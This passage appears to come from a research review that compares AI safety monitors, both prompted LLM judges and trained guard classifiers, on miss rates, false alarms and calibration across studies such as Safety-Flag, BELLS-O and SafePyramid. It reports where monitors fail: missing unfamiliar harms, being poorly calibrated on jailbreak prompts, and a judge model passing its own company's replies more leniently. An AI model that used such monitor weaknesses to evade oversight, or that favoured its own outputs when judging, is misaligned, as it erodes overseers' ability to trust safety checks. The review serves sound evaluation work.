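Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, adapted 16 messages from published descriptions of patients with psychosis and collected responses from four chatbots. Two raters without clinical training then answered seven yes-or-no questions about each of the 64 responses, such as whether it validated a delusion, making 448 judgments each. Clinicians had helped to develop the questions. Kappa between the two raters was 0.80, and they settled their disagreements by discussion.

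Three prompted models answered the same questions. Averaged over 25 runs, kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. The majority vote of the three had a kappa of 0.74. Agreement was much higher on concrete questions. The majority vote's kappa was 0.97 on whether an answer failed to suggest professional help, but only 0.34 on whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion.

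Gemini's kappa of 0.75 measures its agreement with the consensus labels, while the human raters' 0.80 measures their agreement with each other, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Whenever the raters disagreed, the consensus label matched one of them, so each disagreement counts against only one rater. Their average kappa with the consensus must therefore be about 0.90. That figure is inflated because the raters wrote the consensus themselves, and a third person would probably have scored between 0.80 and 0.90.

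The main results also lack confidence intervals. If all 448 judgments were independent, the interval around 0.75 would run from roughly 0.69 to 0.81. The true interval is wider, because the judgments concern only 16 messages, and running the models 25 times does not add messages. The difference of 0.01 between Gemini and the vote is therefore too small to distinguish them.

#### Medical advice with missing information

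In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations and had four models reply. A good reply would acknowledge that something was missing or ask about it. The same four models then judged all 200 replies. Two independent clinicians and the author, a physician, judged 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them.

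The two independent clinicians agreed with a kappa of only 0.47 (95% interval 0.24 to 0.68). One passed 52% of the replies and the other 70%, while the four models passed between 66% and 84%. All four models were more lenient than the stricter clinician, by 14 to 32 percentage points, and the interval for each difference excludes zero. Only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other clinician, by 14 points (interval 4 to 26).

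The stricter clinician rejected 24 replies and accepted 26. The table below shows the misses and false alarms, calculated from the published figures, if those verdicts are treated as correct. The last three rows pool the four models in different ways.

| Rater or pooling rule | Misses (of 24) | False alarms (of 26) | Kappa with stricter clinician | Kappa with other clinician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
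| The other clinician | 11 | 2 | 0.47 (0.24–0.68) | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | 1 | 0.26 (0.04–0.45) | 0.40 (0.11–0.64) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 | 2 | 0.26 (0.04–0.46) | 0.42 (0.12–0.66) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12 | 2 | 0.43 (0.13–0.66) | 0.27 (−0.02–0.47) |
| Grok 4.3 | 9 | 2 | 0.55 (0.30–0.77) | 0.45 (0.19–0.65) |
| Pass if at least two models pass | 16 | 1 | 0.30 (0.08–0.48) | 0.35 (0.07–0.60) |
| Pass if at least three models pass | 12 | 3 | 0.39 (0.07–0.63) | 0.33 (0.04–0.55) |
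| Pass only if all four models pass | 8 | 3 | 0.56 (0.27–0.79) | 0.38 (0.14–0.58) |

GPT-5.5 missed 17 of the 24 rejected replies (71%), but the second clinician would also have passed 11 of them. By this standard, Grok and Gemini did about as well as another clinician, and GPT-5.5 and Claude did worse.

The deletions were automatic, and some did not work as intended. Afrasyab's own audit found that 14 of the 33 distinct messages behind the 50 replies could still be answered. The failed deletions do not explain the leniency, which was greater on the 28 replies where the audit found that relevant clinical information was missing.

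Part of the leniency may come from judges passing replies from their own company's model more often. GPT-5.5 passed 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges passed 70% of them on average. Afrasyab estimates that about 10 points of this gap remain after adjusting for GPT-5.5's general leniency, although for this one model that could be chance. Across all four companies, the effect was statistically significant (p = 0.04). This is a concern for any company that monitors its chatbot with a version of the same model.

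#### Why voting helped in only one study

A majority vote among the models did not beat the best single model in either the psychosis study or the medical study. In the psychosis study, the vote was clearly better than the average single model (0.74 against 0.66). In the medical study, the four models' average kappa with the stricter clinician was 0.38, and the kappa for their majority vote was 0.30 or 0.39, depending on whether a tie counted as a pass.

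The psychosis judges' mistakes evidently overlapped less than the medical judges' did, since Gemini and Kimi had a kappa of only 0.51 with each other. The medical judges mostly erred in the same direction and on the same replies, and all four passed 8 of the 24 replies that the stricter clinician rejected. The psychosis raters also answered narrower questions, seven in all, and largely agreed on the answers, whereas the medical raters made one broad judgment on which even clinicians disagreed.

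Rejecting a reply whenever any model objected produced half as many misses as the two-vote rule. But this rule makes the panel stricter, which helps most when the reference is a strict clinician. Against the more lenient clinician, its kappa was 0.38, lower than three of the four single models' kappas. It also rejected 3 of the 26 acceptable replies (12%), and at that rate reviewers would see mostly false alarms if harmful replies were rare. With only 50 replies, the intervals overlap too much to rank the rules.

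### A comparison that included a trained classifier

The psychosis and medical studies tested only prompted models, so they cannot show whether a purpose-trained classifier would have agreed better with the human raters. Ji and colleagues included one when they released BeaverTails. They collected answers from four chatbots to 140 provocative prompts. Human labellers, a prompted GPT-4 and a guard model trained on BeaverTails then judged each answer.

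GPT-4 agreed with the human labelers more than the guard model did. The guard model should have had an advantage, because the labelers came from the same team that had labeled its training data. GPT-4, the guard model and the labelers disagreed more about the two chatbots that gave more unsafe answers, which suggests that they differed mainly on harmful answers, the ones a monitor needs to catch. However, this was a single comparison from 2023 between an early guard model and a much larger general-purpose one, so the result may reflect the models' size more than their training.

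## Comparisons on the same items

The most direct test of whether safety training makes a better monitor is to run prompted monitors and purpose-trained classifiers on the same items and score them against the same labels. BeaverTails did this in 2023 but tested only one early guard model. Safety-Flag, which Hu released in September 2026, compares four guard models with six general-purpose ones. Other comparisons from 2026 cover newer guards and frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available.

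### The design of Safety-Flag

Hu drew about 200 items from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful, and converted every label to "flag" or "do not flag". BeaverTails, WildGuard and Aegis contain messages sent to chatbots and exchanges with them. XSTest contains harmless prompts that look dangerous and similar prompts that are dangerous. ToxiChat (a different dataset from ToxicChat) contains online conversations, ToxiGen contains statements about social groups, and Ethics contains descriptions of actions that people consider acceptable or immoral. The labels still follow each benchmark's own definition of harm, so a monitor that applied one policy to all seven would probably be marked wrong on some items.

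The general-purpose models all received the same instructions, while the guards used the input formats their developers had designed. Hu left Ethics out of the comparison with the guards because guards are not designed to judge the morality of everyday actions. All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the largest has about 32 billion parameters, so they are far weaker than the models a company would choose for a prompted monitor today.

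### False alarms and misses

The general-purpose models made very different kinds of errors. Across all seven benchmarks, Llama-3.1-8B missed 8% of harmful items and flagged 85% of harmless ones, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of harmful items and flagged 10% of harmless ones. Llama flagged a ToxiGen item in which someone describes coming out to their parents as hard but freeing, and OLMo passed another that argues for keeping disabled children out of public schools.

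The table below covers the six benchmarks other than Ethics. The rates for individual general-purpose models are averages of Hu's per-benchmark figures. The last column is the overall error rate on a test set in which half the items are harmful.

| Monitor | Type | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | Guard | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Aegis 7B | Guard | 19% | 17% | 18% |
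| Llama Guard 3 8B | Guard | 5% | 35% | 20% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Guard | 4% | 50% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | General | 20% | 9% | 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | General | 28% | 8% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | General | 16% | 23% | 19% |
| Mistral-7B | General | 40% | 11% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | General | 11% | 50% | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 82% | 9% | 46% |
| Mean of the six general models | General | 33% | 18% | 26% |

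Hu concludes that guards raise fewer false alarms than general-purpose models, but that several of them miss more harm outside the categories they were built for. The general-purpose models average 32.9% false alarms and 18.2% misses. Llama Guard 3 has far fewer false alarms (4.8%) but nearly twice as many misses (34.5%). WildGuard is better than the general-purpose average on both, with 13.1% false alarms and 10.9% misses.

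That average is not a very good summary, because Llama-3.1-8B raises it so much. The other five models average about 23% false alarms and 20% misses. Their average false-alarm rate is still higher than any guard's, but OLMo-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both have lower rates than the Aegis guard.

The best general-purpose model, Qwen2.5-32B, also comes close to the best guard, WildGuard. WildGuard's false-alarm rate is seven points lower, a difference too large to be chance with about 600 harmless items. Qwen misses less harmful content, but its two-point advantage there could be chance. Hu treats the Qwen result as only indicative because it comes from a single run that mixed two levels of numerical precision.

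WildGuard may also have benefited from training data that overlaps with the WildGuard benchmark. But even if it had made no errors on that benchmark, its error rates on the other five would average 15.7% and 13.1%. Qwen2.5-32B's rates on those five are about 20.6% and 7.6%, which is almost the same overall error. So at worst, WildGuard roughly matches a general-purpose model more than four times its size.

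The narrow scope of ShieldGemma's policy is a simpler explanation for its 50% miss rate. The policy covers only four types of harm, while BeaverTails, where ShieldGemma missed most of the harmful items, covers 14. Those misses would still affect an operator who needs broader coverage, but they are not evidence that ShieldGemma is bad at recognizing the harms it was trained on.

### What the label audit suggests about larger models

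Hu ran two of OpenAI's smaller commercial models, gpt-4.1-mini and gpt-5.4-mini, on all seven benchmarks for reference. They flagged 5.7% and 9.7% of harmless items. Even if all of these false alarms came from the six benchmarks other than Ethics, the models' rates on those six would be at most 7% and 11%, below WildGuard's 13%, so a low false-alarm rate does not require safety-specific training. The two models' miss rates, 24.9% and 19.4%, are harder to compare with WildGuard's because they include Ethics, where Qwen2.5-7B missed nearly half of the harmful items.

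Safety-Flag's best evidence about frontier models comes from a check on its labels. Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 relabel 150 items, 25 from each benchmark except ToxiGen, without seeing the original labels. Kappa with the original labels was 0.89 for GPT-5.5 and 0.87 for Claude. On a balanced sample, that means about 8 and 10 disagreements, or error rates of 5% and 7% if every original label is correct. WildGuard's overall error rate was 12%.

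These error rates come from different mixes of items, since the audit included Ethics and left out ToxiGen. Still, they suggest that a prompted frontier model would do better than any of the ten models in the table.

Aegis accounts for about half of the disagreements. On its 25 items, GPT-5.5's kappa with the labels was 0.68 and Claude's was 0.61, while the two models' kappa with each other was 0.91. These figures are imprecise, since one changed verdict moves kappa by about 0.08. Each model disagreed with four or five labels, and the two models mostly agreed with each other on those items. The models may share a mistake, but it seems more likely that some Aegis labels are wrong or follow an unusual policy, because the labels describe whole conversations and annotators marked many items as ambiguous. If so, Safety-Flag cannot measure how much better than 5% a frontier model is, and a guard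 trained on Aegis labels would score higher for reproducing them.

### How prevalence and the cost of a miss change the ranking

Hu's cost formula weights the two error rates by prevalence and by the relative cost of a miss. Suppose a miss is ten times as costly as a false alarm. With 5% prevalence, the costs per item are

Llama Guard 3: 0.95 × 0.048 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.345 = 0.22

General-purpose mean: 0.95 × 0.329 + 0.05 × 10 × 0.182 = 0.40

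Llama Guard 3 is much better here because nearly all items are harmless and it rarely flags harmless items. When half the items are harmful, it is much worse, at 1.75 against 1.07. The two are equal when about 15% of items are harmful.

The table below adds the best guard, the best general-purpose model, and two programs that don't read the items at all.

| | 1% harmful | 5% harmful | 50% harmful |
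|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 1.75 |
| WildGuard | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| General-purpose mean | 0.34 | 0.40 | 1.07 |
| Pass everything | 0.10 | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| Flag everything | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

When 1% of items are harmful, Llama Guard 3 is the only monitor that is better than having none. At 50%, flagging everything gives a lower loss than using any of the monitors, because a false alarm counts for much less than a miss. Harm is rare in most products, so the first two columns are more realistic, and in those columns the guards do better than general-purpose models of the same generation. WildGuard has a lower loss than Qwen2.5-32B until about 24% of items are harmful.

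These figures are based on the assumptions that error rates on benchmarks carry over to live traffic and that every monitor runs at its default threshold. An operator who can read the token probabilities could lower Llama Guard 3's threshold to get fewer misses but more false alarms, so part of the difference between the monitors comes from where their thresholds are set.

### The same model before and after safety training

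Safety-Flag's guards and general-purpose models differ in size and developer as well as in training. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) isolates the effect of training better, because it compares these policy-trained reasoning models with gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the open models that OpenAI trained further to make them. It also covers gpt-5-thinking, a larger general-purpose model, and OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner.

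| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 moderation data | F1, ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 0.787 | 0.759 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 0.829 | 0.799 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 0.804 | 0.767 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.829 | 0.793 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 0.798 | 0.810 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.828 | 0.813 |

For the first column, OpenAI gave the model several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if the model was right on every one. This makes the scores look low and the differences large. If there were five policies and errors on them were independent, an improvement from 80% to 86% on each policy would raise multi-policy accuracy from 33% to 47%, about the gain the 120b model made.

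Training improved both models on all three tests. The gains on the two public datasets, between 2.5 and 4.2 points of F1, were much smaller than the gains in multi-policy accuracy. Without the extra training, gpt-5-thinking was three points behind the 120b safeguard model on multi-policy accuracy and on the moderation data, but it was ahead on ToxicChat. Size and general ability seem to make up for much of the missing training, but the 20b safeguard model is small enough to be far cheaper to run.

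OpenAI wrote the policies and set the labels for the first test, and it had trained the safeguard models to match its own experts. The models may therefore have learned how OpenAI interprets a policy, which would help less with another company's policies. The report also gives no sample sizes for these tests and no separate rates for misses and false alarms. OpenAI suggests a dedicated classifier for more complex risks, since one trained on enough good labels can still do better, but it provides no figures for this. In OpenAI's own products, small classifiers select the content that Safety Reasoner examines.

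A before-and-after comparison also has to give the two models equivalent instructions. *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* tested both gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard on 7,232 prompts. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis produced it in partnership with NVIDIA, which developed several of the guards tested. The safeguard models received a detailed policy with six worked examples, while the plain models received a short instruction to decide whether a guardrail should block the content. Any difference between their scores therefore combines the effects of training and the prompt, and Artificial Analysis calls the plain models' results exploratory.

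#### Training on many datasets

Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness*, tested ordinary labeled training in a similar way. They measured the F1 of four open models on four test sets before and after fine-tuning them on GuardEval, a collection of more than 130,000 items from 13 existing datasets.

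F1 rose in 14 of 16 comparisons on requests and in all 12 on answers. Some gains were large, such as Llama-3.1-8B's rise from 0.33 to 0.81 on ToxicChat. However, all four test sets come from sources that also supplied training data, so part of the gain may come from learning the annotators' habits.

Both declines came from Microsoft's Phi-4. On WildGuard's requests, it scored 0.86 before training and 0.71 after. Google's Gemma 3 scored 0.86 after training, so on this test set an operator could have done as well by using Phi-4 without the training as by training Gemma 3.

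The fine-tuned Gemma, called GGuard, scored 0.83 on GuardEval's own test set in the paper's headline result, compared with 0.64 for OpenAI's moderation classifier and 0.61 for Llama Guard 3. A more detailed breakdown in the same paper lists lower scores for GGuard, 0.78 on requests and 0.73 on answers. GGuard has an advantage in both results because it was trained on data from the same sources as the test set.

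WildGuard scored 0.89 on its own test set but 0.28 on GuardEval. Judging from the published accuracy figures, about 60% of GuardEval's test requests are harmful, so a program that labeled every request safe would score about 0.29. WildGuard works well elsewhere, so it can probably still recognize some harmful requests. The low score may partly reflect a difference in definitions. GuardEval counts an item as unsafe if any of its source datasets labeled it unsafe, and its categories include stereotypes and offensive language, which WildGuard may not classify as harmful. A formatting problem could also produce such a score.

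### Current models on familiar harms

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) compared much newer monitors. The researchers come from Graz University of Technology, a research mentorship program and a French AI safety nonprofit, and none of them sells guards. They tested 24 monitors on 1,400 requests, ran another test on 1,300 answers, and repeated each evaluation five times. The table shows the monitors that caught the largest share of harmful answers.

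| Monitor | Type | Harmful answers caught | False-alarm rate | Seconds per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | General | 96.1% | 6.9% | 0.44 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | Guard | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | General | 94.6% | 0.2% | 0.76 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | Guard | 94.3% | 0.3% | 0.37 |

No difference in detection between a guard and a general-purpose model in this table is statistically significant. The results on requests were similar. Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% and gpt-oss-120b caught 93.5%. On this evidence, the main reason to choose a guard is speed. The median guard was about five times as fast as the median general-purpose model, or about three times as fast among monitors that run through an online service.

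Waibl and colleagues excluded borderline items, which made the test easier, and used only 300 harmless items for each task. A monitor that flags none of the 300 could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that rate, if 1% of messages were harmful, roughly half of its flags would be false. Repeating the evaluation on the same items does not reduce this uncertainty. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3Guard could therefore create quite different amounts of work for reviewers, and the table would not show it.

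Some of the rankings also depend on how Waibl and colleagues set up each monitor. Qwen3Guard can label an item "controversial", which they counted as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have caught only 88.8% of harmful answers and 82.3% of harmful requests. They also gave every general-purpose model the same very short prompt, which suited some models better than others. In a separate trial on requests, a longer prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy from 74.5% to 84.5%, so that model can do better than the main results show.

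Ministral's first place on harmful answers is also somewhat suspect, because a modified Mistral model wrote the test answers and Ministral comes from the same company. Ministral caught 97% of harmful requests in an early run. Waibl and colleagues suspected that it was recognizing the related model's style, so they had an unrelated model paraphrase the synthetic items. Ministral's figure fell to 94%, while other monitors' scores barely changed. They paraphrased the answers as well, but some of the style may remain.

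### Unfamiliar harms

Qwen3Guard did much worse when the harms were less familiar. *SafePro* (2026) tested monitors on unsafe instructions for AI agents doing professional work. Qwen3Guard detected 10.9% of them and gpt-oss-safeguard 50.5%. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, three prompted models that are cheap by frontier standards, detected 88% to 92%, with F1 scores of 0.93 to 0.95.

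The prompted models' instructions defined the benchmark's harm categories, while Qwen3Guard's categories were fixed during training. This gave the prompted models an advantage, but a prompted monitor would also have it in practice. The size of the gap matters more than its exact cause, because one test result is not enough to choose a guard safely if the guard finds nearly 95% of harmful requests on that test and 11% on another.

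### Long and unusual policies

Policy-trained reasoners are supposed to avoid this problem, since they take the operator's own policy as input. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), from ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, tests how well they apply long policies. It pairs each of 1,000 conversations with three policies and asks monitors to list every rule that the conversation violates. The simplest policies have about 16 independent rules. The second set adds exceptions and conditions, bringing the total to about 29 rules. The third has about 33 rules written in invented terms that the policy itself defines, so a model cannot rely on what it already knows about safety.

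The table shows how often a monitor listed exactly the right rules. In the last two rows, the monitor judged one rule at a time, with the relevant parts of the policy already collected for it.

| Monitor | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
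| GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

When given a whole policy, gpt-oss-safeguard almost never got the right answer if the rules depended on one another. When given one rule at a time, it applied most rules nearly as well as GPT-5.5, so its weakness seems to be in keeping track of a long policy. However, a monitor that checks 29 rules separately has to run 29 times per conversation.

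Language models wrote these policies and determined most of the labels. Some were older models from the same families as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so similarities between them could have raised those two models' scores. This is probably not the main reason for their lead, because Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had no related models involved, matched the labels exactly on 50% and 54% of conversations with independent rules and on about 30% of those with exceptions.

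SafePyramid is much stricter than most operators need. A monitor that finds five of six violated rules gets no credit for an exact match, even though it correctly flags the conversation. The average conversation violates five or six rules, so the test also provides little evidence about false alarms on harmless conversations. Because Zhang and colleagues did not test the plain gpt-oss models, the results don't show whether safety training helped or hurt with long policies.

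Frontier models can also fail to apply short policies that conflict with their training. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three safety-trained models, on the same items under different policies. Under one policy, every mention of self-harm was safe and every mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a request for self-harm support resources. Most of the research team works at Cohere, which develops some of the models tested.

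On a set of prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the models changed only about 5% on average. The models could follow an unfamiliar rule. When the policy said that only ball sports were unsafe, most of them classified sports-related items almost perfectly. But on items that most policies would call harmful and this one allowed, the Claude models and one small Cohere model got between 15% and 45% wrong, and Llama Guard and another safety-trained model also did poorly. Replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "1" and "2", and removing all mention of safety, more than doubled how often the models changed their verdicts under the two revised policies.

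The models were also about as accurate with no policy as with the researchers' standard policy. A monitor can therefore score well on an ordinary benchmark without using the operator's instructions. An operator with an unusual policy would learn more from testing the monitor on items where that policy and a typical one give different answers.

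## Calibration: does stated confidence match accuracy?

The same-item comparisons mostly score each monitor's verdicts at a default threshold. An operator who wants to move that threshold or send doubtful cases to human reviewers also needs to know how reliable the monitor's confidence is.

### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

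P(verdict is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

No finite test set can check this at every value of p, so researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were correct. A reliability diagram plots this share against average confidence. A perfectly calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident one's lie below it. The diagram does not show how many verdicts each bin contains, so a large gap between confidence and accuracy may come from only a few verdicts.

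Expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by the size of its bin:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N is the total. Suppose a monitor gives 200 verdicts. Its confidence is always at least 50%, because it chooses whichever of the two options it rates as more likely.

| Confidence bin | Verdicts | Average confidence | Correct | Gap |
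|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 20 | 60% | 55% | 5 points |
| 70–90% | 40 | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 140 | 98% | 85% | 13 points |

ECE = 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.7 × 13 = 11.6 points

This monitor is overconfident in every bin, so its ECE equals its average confidence (90.6%) minus its accuracy (79%).

Small test sets inflate ECE because chance gaps between confidence and accuracy add to it, whichever direction they go. If a perfectly calibrated monitor gave 20 verdicts with 80% confidence, its accuracy on them would still differ from 80% by about 7 points on average.

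### Guard models from 2023 and 2024

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine guard models on 12 public datasets. Six of the guards can judge requests, and all nine can judge answers. The table shows their average ECE on seven sets of requests and four sets of answers.

| Guard | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 18.8% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 24.0% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 22.0% | 19.4% |
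| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 22.7% | 26.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 23.2% |
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 22.7% |
| MD-Judge | – | 11.4% |
| HarmBench classifier (Mistral) | – | 17.8% |
| HarmBench classifier (Llama) | – | 28.0% |

These are poor results. In 2017, Guo and colleagues found ECEs of about 4% to 10% for most of the image and document classifiers they tested, and considered these classifiers miscalibrated.

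WildGuard's lead on requests depends on two datasets that contain only harmful requests, where its ECE was 4.4% and 6.3%. On the five mixed datasets, its ECE averaged 18.1%, worse than the permissive Aegis guard's 15.5%. A guard that readily labels requests harmful will look well calibrated on a dataset where every request is harmful.

The guards were much worse calibrated on jailbreak prompts, which attackers write to get past a model's safety training, than on the answers to them. ECE ranged from 34.9% to 69.3% on the prompts and from 12.1% to 30.8% on the answers. WildGuard had the lowest ECE on the prompts, but it was still 34.9%, despite an F1 of 92.8%.

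Liu and colleagues found overconfidence in six of the nine guards, but it cannot explain most of WildGuard's ECE. An F1 of 92.8% means that at most 13.4% of WildGuard's verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence cannot add more to ECE than the share of wrong verdicts. If both scores describe the same verdicts, at least 21 points must come from correct verdicts with too little confidence. Reviewers who were sent the low-confidence items would then spend much of their time on jailbreaks that WildGuard had already caught.

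The classifiers' calibration also varied with the chatbot whose answers they judged. WildGuard's ECE was 9.2% on answers from Qwen and 37.3% on answers from Koala. Each chatbot supplied only 33 to 69 answers, so some of this variation is noise.

Another experiment suggests one cause of the poor calibration on answers. Liu and colleagues took 200 requests, half of them harmful, and replaced every answer with a blank space. A blank answer is harmless, but Llama Guard 3 assigned "safe" an average probability of 63% after harmless requests and 16% after harmful ones. The model was evidently classifying the request instead of the answer.

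### Newer guard models

All nine of those guards date from 2023 or 2024. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, report an ECE of 13.8% for Qwen3Guard and 8.8% for their own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard does not predict a verdict word. It hides parts of the message and measures how well it can reconstruct them if the message is labeled "unsafe" and if it is labeled "safe":

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe)

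The score is σ(s), using the same sigmoid function as probes. Lek and colleagues argue that this forces the model to account for the whole message, whereas an ordinary guard model can assign near-certainty based on one suspicious phrase.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports an even lower ECE, 4.3%, for a guard that reads text and images and outputs only a label. In the same comparison, 99.8% of a reasoning guard's scores were at zero or one, which leaves an operator almost no way to adjust the threshold. When false alarms were limited to 1%, its recall fell to about a tenth of what it had been.

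Training for another purpose can also improve calibration. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) reports that training Llama Guard models to be less sensitive to paraphrasing cut their ECE on BeaverTails by 35% to 40%, though Llama Guard 3 8B still had an ECE of about 23%.

The newer figures are encouraging, but they do not show that guards in general are now well calibrated. They come from different datasets, and in two of the three papers the best result came from the researchers' own guard.

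### General-purpose models

Safety-Flag allows a direct comparison between purpose-trained classifiers and prompted models. All six of its general-purpose models were overconfident. Hu found that their confidence averaged 94% and their accuracy averaged 74%. The table is based on all seven benchmarks, and its last two columns use token probabilities.

| Model | Error rate | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, stated confidence | ECE on harmful items | ECE on harmless items |
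|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 13.6% | 12.6% | 8.8% | 8.0% | 17.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.3% | 16.8% | 10.5% | 7.3% | 26.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.5% | 19.5% | 8.6% | 25.0% | 13.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.5% | 19.7% | 16.6% | 8.5% | 32.2% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32.2% | 12.7% | 4.0% | 31.0% | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 36.8% | 18.9% | 3.0% | 73.0% |

Gemma and the two Qwen models had an average confidence of about 99%. When a model is nearly certain of every answer, its ECE is close to its error rate, and for these three models the two differ by no more than about one point.

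Guards were better calibrated on average. On the six benchmarks that Hu used for both kinds of monitor, the general-purpose models had a mean ECE of 20.5%. The guards averaged about 13% on benchmarks with no documented overlap with their training data.

Llama-3.1-8B accounts for much of this difference. Without it, the general-purpose mean ECE falls to about 17%. Qwen2.5-32B, at about 14%, was better calibrated than Llama Guard 3 (15.5%) and ShieldGemma (17.8%), though not as well as WildGuard (9.2%) or the Aegis guard (7.6%). The guards also made fewer errors, 19% on average compared with 26%, which lowers ECE for any monitor that is usually confident. So safety training probably helps calibration, but by less than the averages suggest.

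### Why a low ECE can mislead

Hu ranked five of the six models, leaving out Qwen2.5-32B. Of those five, OLMo-2-7B has both the lowest ECE and the most misses. It was right on only 68% of items, but its average confidence was about 80%, the lowest of the six models, so the gap between confidence and accuracy was small. A monitor can be wrong often and still have a low ECE if its confidence is suitably low.

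Overconfidence on some items can also cancel out underconfidence on others when ECE is calculated over all of them. OLMo was far too confident on harmful items, where it was right less than half the time, and slightly underconfident on harmless ones. Its ECE was 31.0% on harmful items but only 12.7% on both groups combined.

Llama-3.1-8B shows the reverse pattern, flagging almost everything with about 90% confidence. On harmful items, that confidence is close to its 92% accuracy, so its ECE is only 3.0%. On harmless items, it is still about 88% confident but right only 15% of the time, so its ECE is 73.0%.

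Splitting ECE in this way shows where a model goes wrong, but an operator can't use it to judge how far to trust a given flag, because they don't yet know whether the item is harmful. Separate figures for flagged and passed items would be more useful. On Hu's balanced items, only about 52% of Llama's flags were correct.

### Which confidence signal to use

Reviewers benefit most if a monitor's wrong verdicts have lower confidence than its correct ones. A monitor can achieve this even if its stated confidence is far from its actual accuracy. Researchers measure this using coverage and selective risk. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) defines coverage as the share of items that the monitor decides, and selective risk as the error rate on those items. The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is roughly the average selective risk across all levels of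 coverage, so lower is better.

Hu calculated AURC for token probabilities, stated confidence and the agreement among five sampled answers to the same item.

| Model | Token probabilities | Stated confidence | Agreement among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 4.8% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8.2% | 9.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 10.2% | 19.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 13.7% | 15.2% | 23.2% |
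| OLMo-2-7B | 24.6% | 30.5% | 30.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 32.9% | 42.7% |

For every model, token probabilities ranked errors best, while stated confidence had the lower expected calibration error (ECE). Stated confidence was lower on average and therefore closer to the models' accuracy, but its ten-point scale gave many items the same score, so it could not rank those items against one another.

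Agreement among repeated answers is coarser still, because with five answers and two possible verdicts, the majority can only be three, four or five. A model with a strong bias will also often give the same wrong answer all five times, and measuring agreement takes five runs per item. For models whose interfaces hide token probabilities, stated confidence looks like the better substitute, although the evidence comes from only six fairly small models.

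The guards did not consistently rank errors better than the general-purpose models. On the six shared benchmarks, WildGuard (6.9%), the Aegis guard (8.3%) and Llama Guard 3 (9.4%) had lower AURCs than the general-purpose mean of 14.0%, but ShieldGemma's was higher, at 17.4%.

### Temperature scaling

If a monitor is consistently overconfident, an operator can correct its scores without retraining it. Temperature scaling converts the score P into log-odds, divides by a fitted number T, and converts the result back:

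corrected score = σ( log( P / (1 − P) ) / T )

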